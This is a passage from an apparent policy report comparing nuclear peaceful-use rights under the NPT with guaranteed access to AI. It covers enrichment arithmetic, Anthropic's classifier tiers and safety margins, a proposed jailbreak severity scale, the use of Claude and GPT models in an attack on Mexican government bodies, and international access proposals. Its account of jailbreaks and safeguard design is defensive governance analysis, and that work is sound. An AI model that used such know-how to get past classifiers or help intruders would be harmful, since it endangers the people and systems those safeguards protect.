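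Iran's early behaviour fits this theory poorly, because Iran hid work that it would hardly have needed to hide if Article IV had provided good enough cover. The claim to a peaceful purpose became more useful after the work was discovered, when Iran could present the same plants as an exercise of its rights. Much of the argument then shifted from what Iran had concealed to what treaty members are allowed to do. The US government concluded that the undeclared programme had aimed at weapons, and in 2011 the IAEA reported information about its possible military side. In 2026, governments were still arguing about Iran's intentions.

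The appeal to Article IV has also earned Iran some sympathy from governments that resent the suppliers' controls, though not from those that fear an Iranian bomb. In PassBlue's *Will the NPT Review End Successfully* (2026), Olamide Samuel of the Open Nuclear Network, a think tank, says that Iran's advocacy of the rights of states without nuclear weapons gave it credibility as a vice-president of that year's Review Conference. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, had nominated Iran. The United States, Britain, Australia and the United Arab Emirates objected immediately, and only Russia spoke in support of the nomination.

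North Korea's cover lasted only months once inspectors arrived. It joined the treaty in 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until 1992. It then declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but the IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times. When the agency asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. The stock audit can expose a false account of declared material, but it is much harder to prove what a state intends to do with material it has declared honestly.

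Governments have completely removed a peaceful excuse for weapons work once, by turning against all nuclear explosions. Sokolski writes that other states had strongly suspected both India and Russia of using "peaceful" explosions to disguise weapons tests. Nobody needed the canals that such explosions were meant to dig, but power stations do need enriched fuel, so governments have not managed to remove enrichment as an excuse.

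### Article IV as a head start

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT. Article X allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it states which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and does not require it to return anything. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea had frozen its plutonium reactor, and inspectors were monitoring about 8,000 used fuel rods. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal in January 2003, extracted plutonium from the rods and tested a bomb in October 2006.

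North Korea is an imperfect example of Article IV protecting a weapons programme. It was in breach of its safeguards agreement well before it left the treaty, so its route was not wholly lawful. It had also built the reactor largely by itself, with little help from the treaty's promise of "the fullest possible exchange" of technology. Membership did give it time, however, and it kept the fuel rods.

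Enrichment offers a more lawful path, because most of the effort comes at the beginning. In natural uranium about one atom in 140 is uranium-235. To reach 5 percent, roughly the upper limit for ordinary power-station fuel, a plant has to strip away about 120 of the other 139 atoms. Getting from there to weapon grade means removing most of the remaining 19. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. If a plant starts with natural uranium and its waste still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, the standard formula gives these figures:

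| Share of uranium-235 in the product | Work per kilogram of uranium-235 | Portion of the work needed for 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent (power-station fuel) | 144 units | 67% |
| 20 percent (start of the "highly enriched" range) | 192 units | 89% |
| 60 percent | 209 units | 97% |
| 90 percent (weapon grade) | 214 units | 100% |

A state that makes only reactor fuel has thus already done two-thirds of the work needed to enrich that uranium to bomb grade. It would still have to build the weapon, which Article II forbids.

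The NPT sets no upper limit on enrichment. A 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 percent, but President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* names that withdrawal as a complication in the present dispute. Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent at plants that the IAEA inspected. The agency estimated that Iran held about 440 kg of this uranium in June 2025, which contains more than ten times the "significant quantity" of uranium-235. Iran was still a member of the treaty in May 2026.

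A state with a head start towards a bomb may never finish it, because rivals who see it getting close can attack before it withdraws from the NPT, as happened to Iran. Rivals may also attack when inspectors have found nothing wrong. Israel destroyed an Iraqi research reactor in 1981 although it was under IAEA safeguards, and the 1985 Review Conference expressed "profound concern", as Sanaa Alvira recalls in *The NPT at a Crossroads* (2026), a collection from Pugwash, an international network of scientists. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria had been building in secret. Sokolski calls that attack a clear vote of no confidence in the inspection system. Permission to come close to a weapon can therefore endanger honest states too, since their neighbours have to guess their intentions.

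### How suppliers tightened the terms

After India's test, exporting states founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1974 and published common guidelines in 1977. The older Zangger Committee had listed only the specialised equipment for which the NPT requires safeguards. The Suppliers Group's guidelines now extend to dual-use equipment and are especially strict on enrichment and reprocessing. Since 1992 the group has also expected nearly every buyer without recognised nuclear-weapon status to put all its nuclear material under safeguards, including material it did not import. The Indian reactor could not have qualified for export under that condition. The group's rules mainly reduce the head start that imports can give a weapons programme, because a state that can't buy an enrichment plant has to develop one itself.

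The Additional Protocol makes it harder to hide a weapons programme behind a civilian one. The IAEA adopted it in 1997, after inspectors checking Iraq's declared material had missed a secret weapons programme there. States that accept the protocol report on their uranium mines, research on making fuel and manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors may visit places with no declared material at short notice and take samples. But the protocol is voluntary, so the states that most need watching can stay out. Iran applied it without ratifying it from 2003 to 2006 and again under the 2015 agreement, and stopped both times when its relations with the West broke down.

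The United States adds further terms through cooperation agreements, which its law requires before major nuclear exports. These agreements normally allow the United States to demand the return of equipment and material if the partner tests a nuclear device or ends its safeguards. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates also agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, though it may ask to renegotiate if the United States gives another Middle Eastern state better terms. Such an agreement addresses the head start more directly than the NPT does, because a partner that leaves the treaty is still bound by its promise to the supplier.

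Many states without nuclear weapons object that they gave up the bomb expecting access in return, and that after they had signed, suppliers added conditions that the treaty does not contain. Iran Daily accuses Washington of eroding Article IV in this way. Iran has an obvious interest in saying so, but other states have also resisted new limits. According to Sokolski, when Bush asked states without fuel-making plants to renounce them, Australia, Canada, South Africa, Jordan and Argentina declined, as did Iran. Alvira reports that states without nuclear weapons insist that IAEA assistance must not depend on requirements beyond the agency's mandate. In the same Pugwash collection, Cesar Jaramillo complains that these states have continued to show restraint while the nuclear-armed states have reinterpreted their own obligations, above all the duty to negotiate disarmament.

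The suppliers reply that controls make trade easier, because exporters are more willing to sell when they have some confidence that the buyer will not divert the goods. Their legal argument is also stronger, since the NPT does not forbid such conditions. The charge of unfairness is harder to dismiss. A government can reject American terms, but it may have no other supplier if the other exporters follow the same guidelines. The 2008 exemption also gave India, which had never joined the treaty and kept its weapons, access to nuclear trade without the full safeguards that members must accept.

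### What the 2026 Review Conference did

NPT members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 to review the treaty. Their agenda, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reproduces, listed Article IV specifically in relation to the safeguards required by Article III. For the third time in a row, the conference adopted no outcome document, so it adopted no decision on peaceful uses.

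Before the meeting, Alvira doubted that this part of the agenda would produce more than weak statements. She saw some room for agreement on uses of nuclear technology outside power generation, such as cancer treatment, but the United States refused to accept references to climate change or the UN's development goals. American, British and French working papers promoted the growth of peaceful nuclear technology and did not mention attacks on nuclear facilities, while Iran proposed a working group to investigate such attacks. The newsletter *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 5* lists access to nuclear energy and export controls among the issues that divided the conference committees.

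The most visible obstacle at the end of the 2026 NPT Review Conference was a paragraph about Iran. An earlier draft had supported a diplomatic solution. A new version on 21 May replaced this with the line "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons" (Elbahtimy 2026, *One Day To Go*). Article II already requires this of Iran, so the dispute was presumably about naming one country. According to diplomats cited in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball 2026), the US delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected the reference and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward.

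The unadopted draft did contain a section on peaceful uses. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), it kept general wording about attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities but dropped the safety principles for Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia power plant, which Russia occupies. In the closing session, the US representative accused Iran of refusing access to inspectors and stockpiling uranium enriched to levels with no civilian purpose. Iran's representative rejected the claim that his country had been two weeks from a nuclear weapon.

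Iran could hold out because the conference decides by consensus, which lets any member block an outcome document. That power does not come from Article IV. The treaty's legal obligations continue without an outcome document, but Elbahtimy (2026) argues in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that it is a mistake to take comfort from this, because a treaty also depends on its members' willingness to keep investing in it. The next review conference is due in 2031.

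### Which protection mattered most

No violator has successfully used Article IV as a legal defence. It has been more useful as a cover story, mainly for Iran, although inspectors and foreign intelligence services kept finding reasons to doubt it. The most serious of the three problems is the head start that a peaceful programme gives a state towards a weapon. The material is already in the country when the government decides to leave the treaty, so the head start doesn't depend on anyone believing the state or accepting its legal case.

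The right to peaceful nuclear energy has rarely protected a weapons programme. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) observes that far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts in the 1960s feared. Four states have them besides the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so North Korea is the only one of the four that built its programme as a member. Removing the right to peaceful energy from the treaty would probably not have stopped North Korea, because Article X would still have let it leave and keep its fuel rods.

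## Can peaceful uses of AI be told apart from harmful ones?

An inspector visiting a data centre would find no physical trace separating permitted computations from prohibited ones, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out. A chip that has modelled a vaccine looks the same afterwards as one that has written ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can measure enrichment to tell power-station fuel from bomb material, and plutonium samples exposed North Korea's false declaration to the IAEA.

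### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use and that AI does not. It reasoned that power stations need neither bomb-grade enrichment nor reprocessing, so anyone doing either intends to build a weapon. The nuclear line is less clear than that, because some civilian programmes reprocess fuel and enriching uranium for reactors is already most of the work of enriching it to bomb grade. Still, any limit governments set on enrichment is a percentage that instruments can measure, and AI has no comparable number.

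The IAEA also bases its inspection deadlines on how long it estimates a state would need to make a weapon. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, argue that nobody can yet make such an estimate for AI, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and researchers poorly understand how computing power translates into performance. Once a model is finished, switching to harmful use may take no time at all, since an engineer at the water utility could send a permitted request and then a forbidden one a minute later.

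A stock audit would not help either, because a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original. The most awkward difference, though, is that peaceful and harmful uses can begin with the same act. An engineer who wants to repair a pump controller and an intruder who wants to seize it both have to find the flaw first, and they may ask for it in the same words and get the same answer. Their purposes become visible only when one installs a repair and the other breaks in.

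### Computing power as a substitute for uranium

Governments can, however, count the advanced chips needed to train the largest models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the one for nuclear material. Each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. A government would also find it hard to hide the largest training run possible by 2030, which Belfield estimates would need tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of power, the demand of a city of a million people.

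In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) gives three reasons why policymakers favour controlling computing power. Large training runs draw enough electricity to be detected, governments can restrict access to chips by licensing exports, and engineers can count the operations performed. It may also be possible to tell kinds of computing work apart, although electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic, with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. That figure comes from data centres whose operators cooperated, and Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator who disguises the work.

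Others reject the comparison with uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. Smugglers have already moved advanced chips into China on a large scale, Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Belfield concedes that the proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training over many sites. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run.

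Monitoring computing power is a fairly good way to identify who is building a frontier model, but it reveals little about how people use a finished one. The intruder who used Claude and GPT models against Mexican government bodies did not need a data centre, and a meter on the chips that served the intruder's requests would have recorded ordinary commercial traffic. To tell peaceful uses of a finished model from harmful ones, a supplier has to look at the requests.

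### How a developer sorts requests

In June 2026, a dispute with the US government over a reported jailbreak interrupted access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic later published an unusually detailed account of how it tells peaceful uses from harmful ones. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has strong model safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners.

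According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers on Fable 5 sort requests about computer security into benign, ambiguous and harmful. A request to chain together several exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) is harmful. A request to search software for flaws is ambiguous, because a defender might well send it. The classifiers block both kinds. They also block some requests that are probably benign, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic calls this extra band of blocked requests the safety margin. If a classifier misjudges a harmful request as slightly safer than it is, the margin means the request is still blocked. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate honest users. Blocked requests go to a weaker model, so the user usually gets some answer.

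In a later document, Anthropic divided security work into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, authorised break-in tests, security tests of industrial controllers | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a safety margin |
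| Benign use | Repairing known flaws, installing updates, analysing logs | Allow, apart from errors |

The prohibited category does not depend on proof of bad intent. Anthropic admits that defenders regularly use some of the techniques in this category, such as evading antivirus software, but blocks them because attackers would gain far more than defenders. In the earlier example, the water utility's request to test its own control software falls in the next category down, high-risk dual use, so Fable 5 would probably have refused it while helping the same engineers install an update.

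The boundary also depends on what other developers' models can do. Anthropic tried to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find, and was less concerned about flaws that any of them could find. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the successor model was allowed to search for software flaws in general, though the safeguards still redirected exploit writing, break-in tests and the scanning of compiled programs to weaker models. The company expected about 60 percent fewer interventions in an average session with its coding tool. Searching for flaws was just as dual-use in September as it had been in June, so a recipient whose access depends on such a category needs to know who may change it.

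### Grading a jailbreak

Some users will get past the classifiers, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof. Jailbreaks vary widely in what they unblock. A minor one unblocks only requests inside the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unblocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 at the end of June.

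The industry had no agreed way to describe these differences, so governments had no agreed standard for when to act. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
- breadth of capability gain, or how many different targets and tasks the same technique works on;
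- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational.

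Anthropic illustrates that rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Measuring danger against what attackers already have is sensible, since blocking information they can get elsewhere protects nobody. But whenever one developer releases a more capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of other developers' models score as less severe on this scale, even though attackers as a group have become more dangerous. The companies drafting the scale also sell the models it will be used to score, which is a good reason for governments to do some of the scoring.

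### A million requests

A classifier with a safety margin can block many benign requests. In a hypothetical case, a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The classifier catches 99 percent of the harmful ones, so 10 pass. It also wrongly blocks 5 percent of the other 999,000, or 49,950 benign requests. Only about one in 51 blocked requests is harmful. Although the classifier is rather accurate, harmful requests are so rare that its small error rate on benign ones accounts for nearly all of the blocks.

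Now suppose the supplier vets its users, which cuts harmful requests to 10 in a million. With no classifier, the same 10 get through, and the supplier blocks no benign requests.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests that pass | Benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, no vetting | 10 | 49,950 |
| Vetting, no classifier | 10 | 0 |
| Vetting and the same classifier | 0.1 on average | about 50,000 |

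The last row helps to explain why suppliers loosen safeguards for users they have vetted. Among the general public, the classifier blocks about 50 benign requests for each harmful one it stops, compared with about 5,000 among vetted users. A supplier might still accept blocking that many benign requests if a single harmful one could lead to an epidemic.

The example makes vetting look better than it is. The zero in the table counts only requests from people who were let in, and leaves out those that honest users would have sent had they not failed the check. If those users would have sent more than 5 percent of the benign requests, which could easily happen, vetting blocks more legitimate requests than the classifier did. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, warn that tests of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions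 over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South.

Thieves also have reason to steal vetted accounts. A single thief who sent 1,000 harmful requests from one would leave the supplier facing as many harmful requests as it did at the start, without a classifier to stop 990 of them.

The harms also differ in severity, which the arithmetic does not account for. Ten requests for a clumsy fraudulent email matter much less than ten requests for help with a pathogen, and a corrupt specialist who passes vetting may have the skill and equipment to use the answers about the pathogen. Misclassifying a benign request also does more harm in some cases than in others. A student who gets a weaker model's answer loses little, whereas a hospital fighting off a network intruder could lose hours. With an average error rate of 5 percent, a novelist might almost never be interrupted while a security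 engineer is interrupted constantly.

Finally, the example treats the 99 percent as fixed, but real attackers adapt. Anthropic reports that its retrained classifier blocks more than 99 percent of attempts that use the one technique at issue in June, but also flags more benign requests in routine programming. That figure does not measure the share of all harmful requests the classifier catches.

### Restricting access in biology

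The same problem is more acute in biology. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that came from isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. A request for help with either kind of work could come from a pharmaceutical company or from someone who wants to harm people.

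Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported an immediate backlash from AI researchers because questions were rerouted to an older model. By August the company had rewritten the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts, and its tests showed about 85 percent fewer biology requests going to a weaker model. Most of the improvement was in questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional researchers still could not use the model for their work. The better classifier did not resolve ambiguous requests, and for those Anthropic turned to vetting users. OpenAI has taken a similar course and acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can get in the way of beneficial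 research.

Specialised biological models provide even fewer clues about a user's purpose. Many learn from DNA or protein sequences and produce new designs or predictions without any conversation in which the user might reveal their aims. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) observes that such models have no representation of intent and cannot refuse requests, so most of the protection has to come from controls around them.

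Carter and Butchello propose matching those controls to the tool, and they sort biological AI tools into four risk levels. A tool that scores whether a protein will bind to another molecule is at the lowest level and needs no restriction. A model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked against new laboratory results is at the highest level. A gene-therapy tool that redesigns a harmless virus to evade existing immunity is at level three, partly because it is unlikely to work on other viruses.

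The form of access then changes what a user must prove. To use the gene-therapy tool through an API, a researcher would have to be identifiable and belong to a legitimate institution or group. To download the model, the researcher would also need a reason for using it. To download a tool at the highest level, a user needs a specific project, which the supplier can check against grant documents or with a colleague. Carter and Butchello accept lighter checks for an API because the host keeps control of the tool. An API also suits laboratories that lack the computers or expertise to run a model themselves, so API access may reach more people than downloads.

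A supplier can also restrict the training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes ranking data by hazard and keeping the most dangerous data in controlled computing environments. Approved researchers would work there under continuous monitoring, and the system could block dangerous sequences from leaving.

There is little evidence yet on how well any of this works. Carter and Butchello based their framework on six case studies, 15 further interviews and a workshop, so it rests on informed judgement rather than a trial. A month after publishing it, NTI was still planning a platform to demonstrate managed access in practice. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for testing when models refuse biological requests, notes that checks based on institutional affiliation exist in neighbouring fields but that nobody has systematically deployed them for AI biosecurity. So no one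 can yet fill in the vetting row of the table with real numbers for how many misusers vetting keeps out or how many honest researchers it turns away.

Biology has a safeguard that computer security lacks. A biological design can't harm anyone until someone makes it, and many users would have to order the DNA from a company. These companies already screen customers, and they often ask the institution's biosafety officer to sign off on worrying orders. A working exploit can be used without a supplier, so the AI developer may be the last party able to stop it.

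### What a request leaves open

The text of a request is enough to judge the clearest cases. A developer can refuse to write ransomware without asking who wants it, and can help anyone install a security update. For requests between these extremes, Anthropic says the question that matters is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The text alone cannot answer that, because a user can lie about owning the system they want to test.

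Checking who the user is can settle part of the question. The water utility can prove that it exists, that it operates the pumps and that the engineer works there. This establishes its authority to test the controllers, but not what the engineer wants. *BioTIER* lists the difficulty of verifying intent, not just identity, among the obstacles to giving different users different access, along with shared and forged credentials.

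Only later conduct can show whether the utility repairs the flaws it finds or the engineer starts probing a neighbour's waterworks. A series of requests is also more informative than a single one. With the invented error rates above, and if errors were independent, an innocent user who sent ten requests would have about a 6 in 100,000 chance of having five or more blocked, while someone who sent ten harmful requests would almost certainly have at least five blocked. Real errors are not independent, since a virologist asks about viruses all day, so a run of blocks is a reason to ask questions before closing the account. A patient attacker may also spread a project over many innocent-looking steps. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening system for AI-designed genetic material. The system monitors whole sessions for this reason, though the paper rates this monitoring as necessary but not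 sufficient.

All of this requires someone to keep and read the records. Companies dislike leaving their confidential work with a supplier, and for Fable 5.1 Anthropic announced a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud. Anthropic says it can still detect misuse this way, but by default the customer does any human review. That should work if a rogue engineer is deceiving an honest utility, but if the utility's managers or the state that owns it ordered the attack, they would be reviewing their own conduct.

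## Who has proposed or promised guaranteed access to AI, and on what terms?

The main proposals for guaranteed access to AI set conditions for whole states. A state would qualify by regulating its AI developers and letting outsiders check that it does, and its hospitals and water utilities would get access through it. This partly avoids the problem that a supplier often can't tell from a request what its sender intends. Researchers published four detailed proposals of this kind between 2023 and 2025. Governments have also promised access, but on much looser terms.

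### Reasons for a guarantee

The fairness argument for guaranteed access is that some people might otherwise miss out. Dennis and colleagues point out that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty and AI could raise productivity and improve public services where they live. The market may bring those benefits to rich countries first. Some countries can't buy the leading products at any price. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria from their chatbots and APIs.

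A guarantee may be unnecessary for most other countries, because software spreads easily and companies want customers in growing economies. Without one, though, access could end, and a hospital needs to know it will continue before reorganising its work around a model. The countries with the most to gain from a guarantee are probably those that suppliers deliberately exclude, but suppliers are least willing to sign one with them.

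Sharing AI can also protect the supplier. Cyberattacks cross borders, so a supplier that helps a foreign utility repair its software may block a route into its own networks. Dennis and colleagues compare this with the US practice of sharing satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in orbit. But sharing a collision warning gives away less than sharing a model that finds software flaws, so the comparison supports sharing repairs more than sharing the model.

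Access could also be a reward for accepting limits. Safety rules burden the countries that follow them, so each country may prefer to ignore the rules while others comply. Restricting the best AI to countries that follow the rules gives each one a stronger reason to do so. All four proposals rely on some version of this bargain, and three of them borrow openly from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

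Finally, a state that can count on a share of the benefits has less reason to build a rival system. Suppose a government could spend 20 units on a project with a one-in-four chance of winning a prize worth 100. On average, the government would come out 5 ahead. If the leading state offers a share worth 10 to governments that stay out of the race, this government does better to accept. But if it sees only a 40 percent chance that the leader will keep its word, the offer is worth 4 on average, and the government does better to build.

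The form of sharing also matters. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology makes a race more likely, because it narrows the gap and gives the country that is behind a better chance of winning. In the example, if shared technology raised the chance from 25 to 40 percent, the project would gain 20 on average, twice the value of the share. Sharing medicines or money instead makes losing the race less painful without making it much easier to win, although a government can spend the money on chips.

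### Reasons against one

Suppliers worry most that wider access will spread dangerous capabilities. It could help attackers break into computer networks, automate disinformation or develop biological weapons, and the results could harm people in other countries. This is a good reason to offer hosted models rather than downloads, but a weaker reason to refuse every kind of guarantee.

A guarantee also reduces the supplier's leverage. Dennis and colleagues note that officials in the Trump administration want to promote American AI abroad to counter rivals' influence. Access is useful for this partly because the government can take it away. A government that has promised to keep supplying AI can't credibly threaten to stop, which is why recipients want the promise. If a supplier breaks its promise after a country has planned around the technology, the country may end up more vulnerable than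 if it had never been offered anything.

Conditions can also make recipients dependent on the supplier. A supplier might forbid recipients from developing competing models or require them to use its cloud services. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, many projects for transferring green technology came with intellectual property terms that made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology.

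The remaining objection is that recipients may take the benefits and then ignore what they agreed to do in return. How serious this is depends on what they have received and whether anyone can take it back. The four proposals address this problem differently.

### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club led by the United States and its democratic allies. These countries together contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the AI chip supply chain, so they could shut others out. The name echoes "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology.

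The members that stand to gain most from AI would have to contribute to programmes that spread the benefits, especially to poorer members. O'Keefe suggests subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, training, and cash. Recipients would help write these commitments from the beginning, partly because many of them think the nuclear system delivered less than they were promised.

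In return, every member would hold its frontier developers to common safety standards, monitor large-scale providers of computing power, and help keep high-risk systems away from non-members. Most states willing to accept these terms could join. Experts from a central organisation would check compliance, members would evaluate each other, and powerful states would contribute findings from their intelligence services. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software.

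O'Keefe recognises that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep what it had received, such as chips or model weights. He concludes that the benefits must be generous enough to attract members but must not undermine the agreement if a member defects. Some of the benefits he lists meet the second condition better than others. The remaining members could end a defector's subsidised use of a hosted model on the day of expulsion, but they couldn't recover cash, model weights or the training its engineers had received, and they would have to physically seize any chips.

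A member planning to cheat would therefore prefer chips and weights to hosted models. Honest members that want independence from Washington would too, and the club would struggle to tell the two apart. Offering only hosted models would be safer, but it would disappoint the states that most want protection against sudden withdrawal of access.

Those states might also distrust whoever judges their compliance. O'Keefe wants procedures that restrain the more powerful members when they coordinate export controls, but he doesn't explain how a state accused of a breach could defend itself or appeal against expulsion. A small country could reasonably fear that its AI rules would be found inadequate because of a dispute over something else.

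The threat of expulsion also works only while the club's members control the best chips. China already offers technology with fewer conditions and is trying to build its own chip industry. O'Keefe thinks China's success would seriously weaken the plan unless China joined. He also expects governments to find it harder to regulate their own AI projects than those of private companies, and government projects may well become more common as AI becomes more important to national security.

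### An AI agency and a chip agreement

Belfield proposes two institutions. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier AI, monitor whether countries met them, and promote access. Its efforts to promote access would include help with skills and computing infrastructure, and joint projects for the public good. A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries an incentive to comply, because its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.

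A state that stopped complying would lose the right to import these chips until it complied again. It would keep the chips it already had, but new generations appear so quickly that those would be outdated within years or even months. This penalty works well against recipients who take the benefits and then cheat, because no one has to take any chips back. It works less well against a government planning a single attack, since an old chip can still run a harmful model.

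The agreement would not affect most chip trade. Belfield estimates that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The agreement would also need few participants, because the critical suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He thinks these countries would want to join to prevent the growth of "compute havens", places with weak rules that attract AI developers.

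A compliant state would be allowed to buy chips, but nobody would have to sell them to it. When chips are scarce, a poor country could pass every inspection and still wait behind richer customers. The agency might help through its promotional work, but its duty to do that work would be as general as the IAEA's duty to promote nuclear energy.

Belfield raises three objections to his own proposal. One is that the restrictions would encourage smuggling. He replied in 2024 that existing export controls already do so and that the amounts were fairly small, but later evidence of large-scale smuggling into China makes this reply less convincing. Critics could also call the agreement unfair because, like the nuclear treaty, it would allow some states a dangerous capability and deny it to others. Big chip buyers without strong AI rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent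 it most.

The third objection is that the agreement would antagonise China. Belfield answers that it would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips, which the export controls of the time did not. But he expects that the agency would probably consist of US allies. Beijing would then need approval from inspectors it did not control, and it seems unlikely to agree to that.

### Certifying whole jurisdictions

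*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) uses civil aviation as its main model. The United States can bar another country's airlines if that country's regulator fails to meet international safety standards, even if a particular airline is careful. The proposed International AI Organization would likewise examine countries, not companies. To earn a certificate, a country would have to write the international standards into its law and show that it can enforce them.

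Certified countries could trade freely in AI with each other. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export AI chips, models and products to those countries. A country that lost its certificate could therefore lose both customers and suppliers. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for receiving sensitive exports but probably not sufficient, because governments already consider other factors when deciding who may buy.

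A country that stops trading with a rule-breaker usually hurts its own companies, so each country would rather leave the punishment to others. To address this, Trager and colleagues suggest that states should have to write the trade restrictions into their own law before they can be certified. The restrictions would then apply by default, and anyone who wanted to spare the offender would have to make the political effort to change the law.

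The plan would affect countries unequally. A ban on imports would matter much more to a country that sells AI products abroad than to one that sells none, so poorer countries would be affected most by the restrictions on exports. Many of them can't afford an expert AI regulator, and certification could penalise them for this unless they had help. Trager and colleagues propose that the organisation monitor companies for any country that asks, with members sharing the cost.

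Advanced countries worry that inspectors will take their developers' secrets. National regulators would therefore deal with the companies, while the international body would judge the regulators. Stopping uncertified software at a border would be hard, and the paper acknowledges that governments would need to develop their export controls further to do it.

Certifying countries also separates misuse by an individual from misuse by a state. If an engineer at the water utility attacked a neighbour's waterworks, the utility's country could keep its certificate by investigating and punishing the engineer. It would risk losing the certificate if it habitually let such people go unpunished. But the plan covers only civilian AI and leaves military and intelligence systems to separate negotiations, so it doesn't settle what should happen when a government with excellent civilian rules orders an attack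 itself.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

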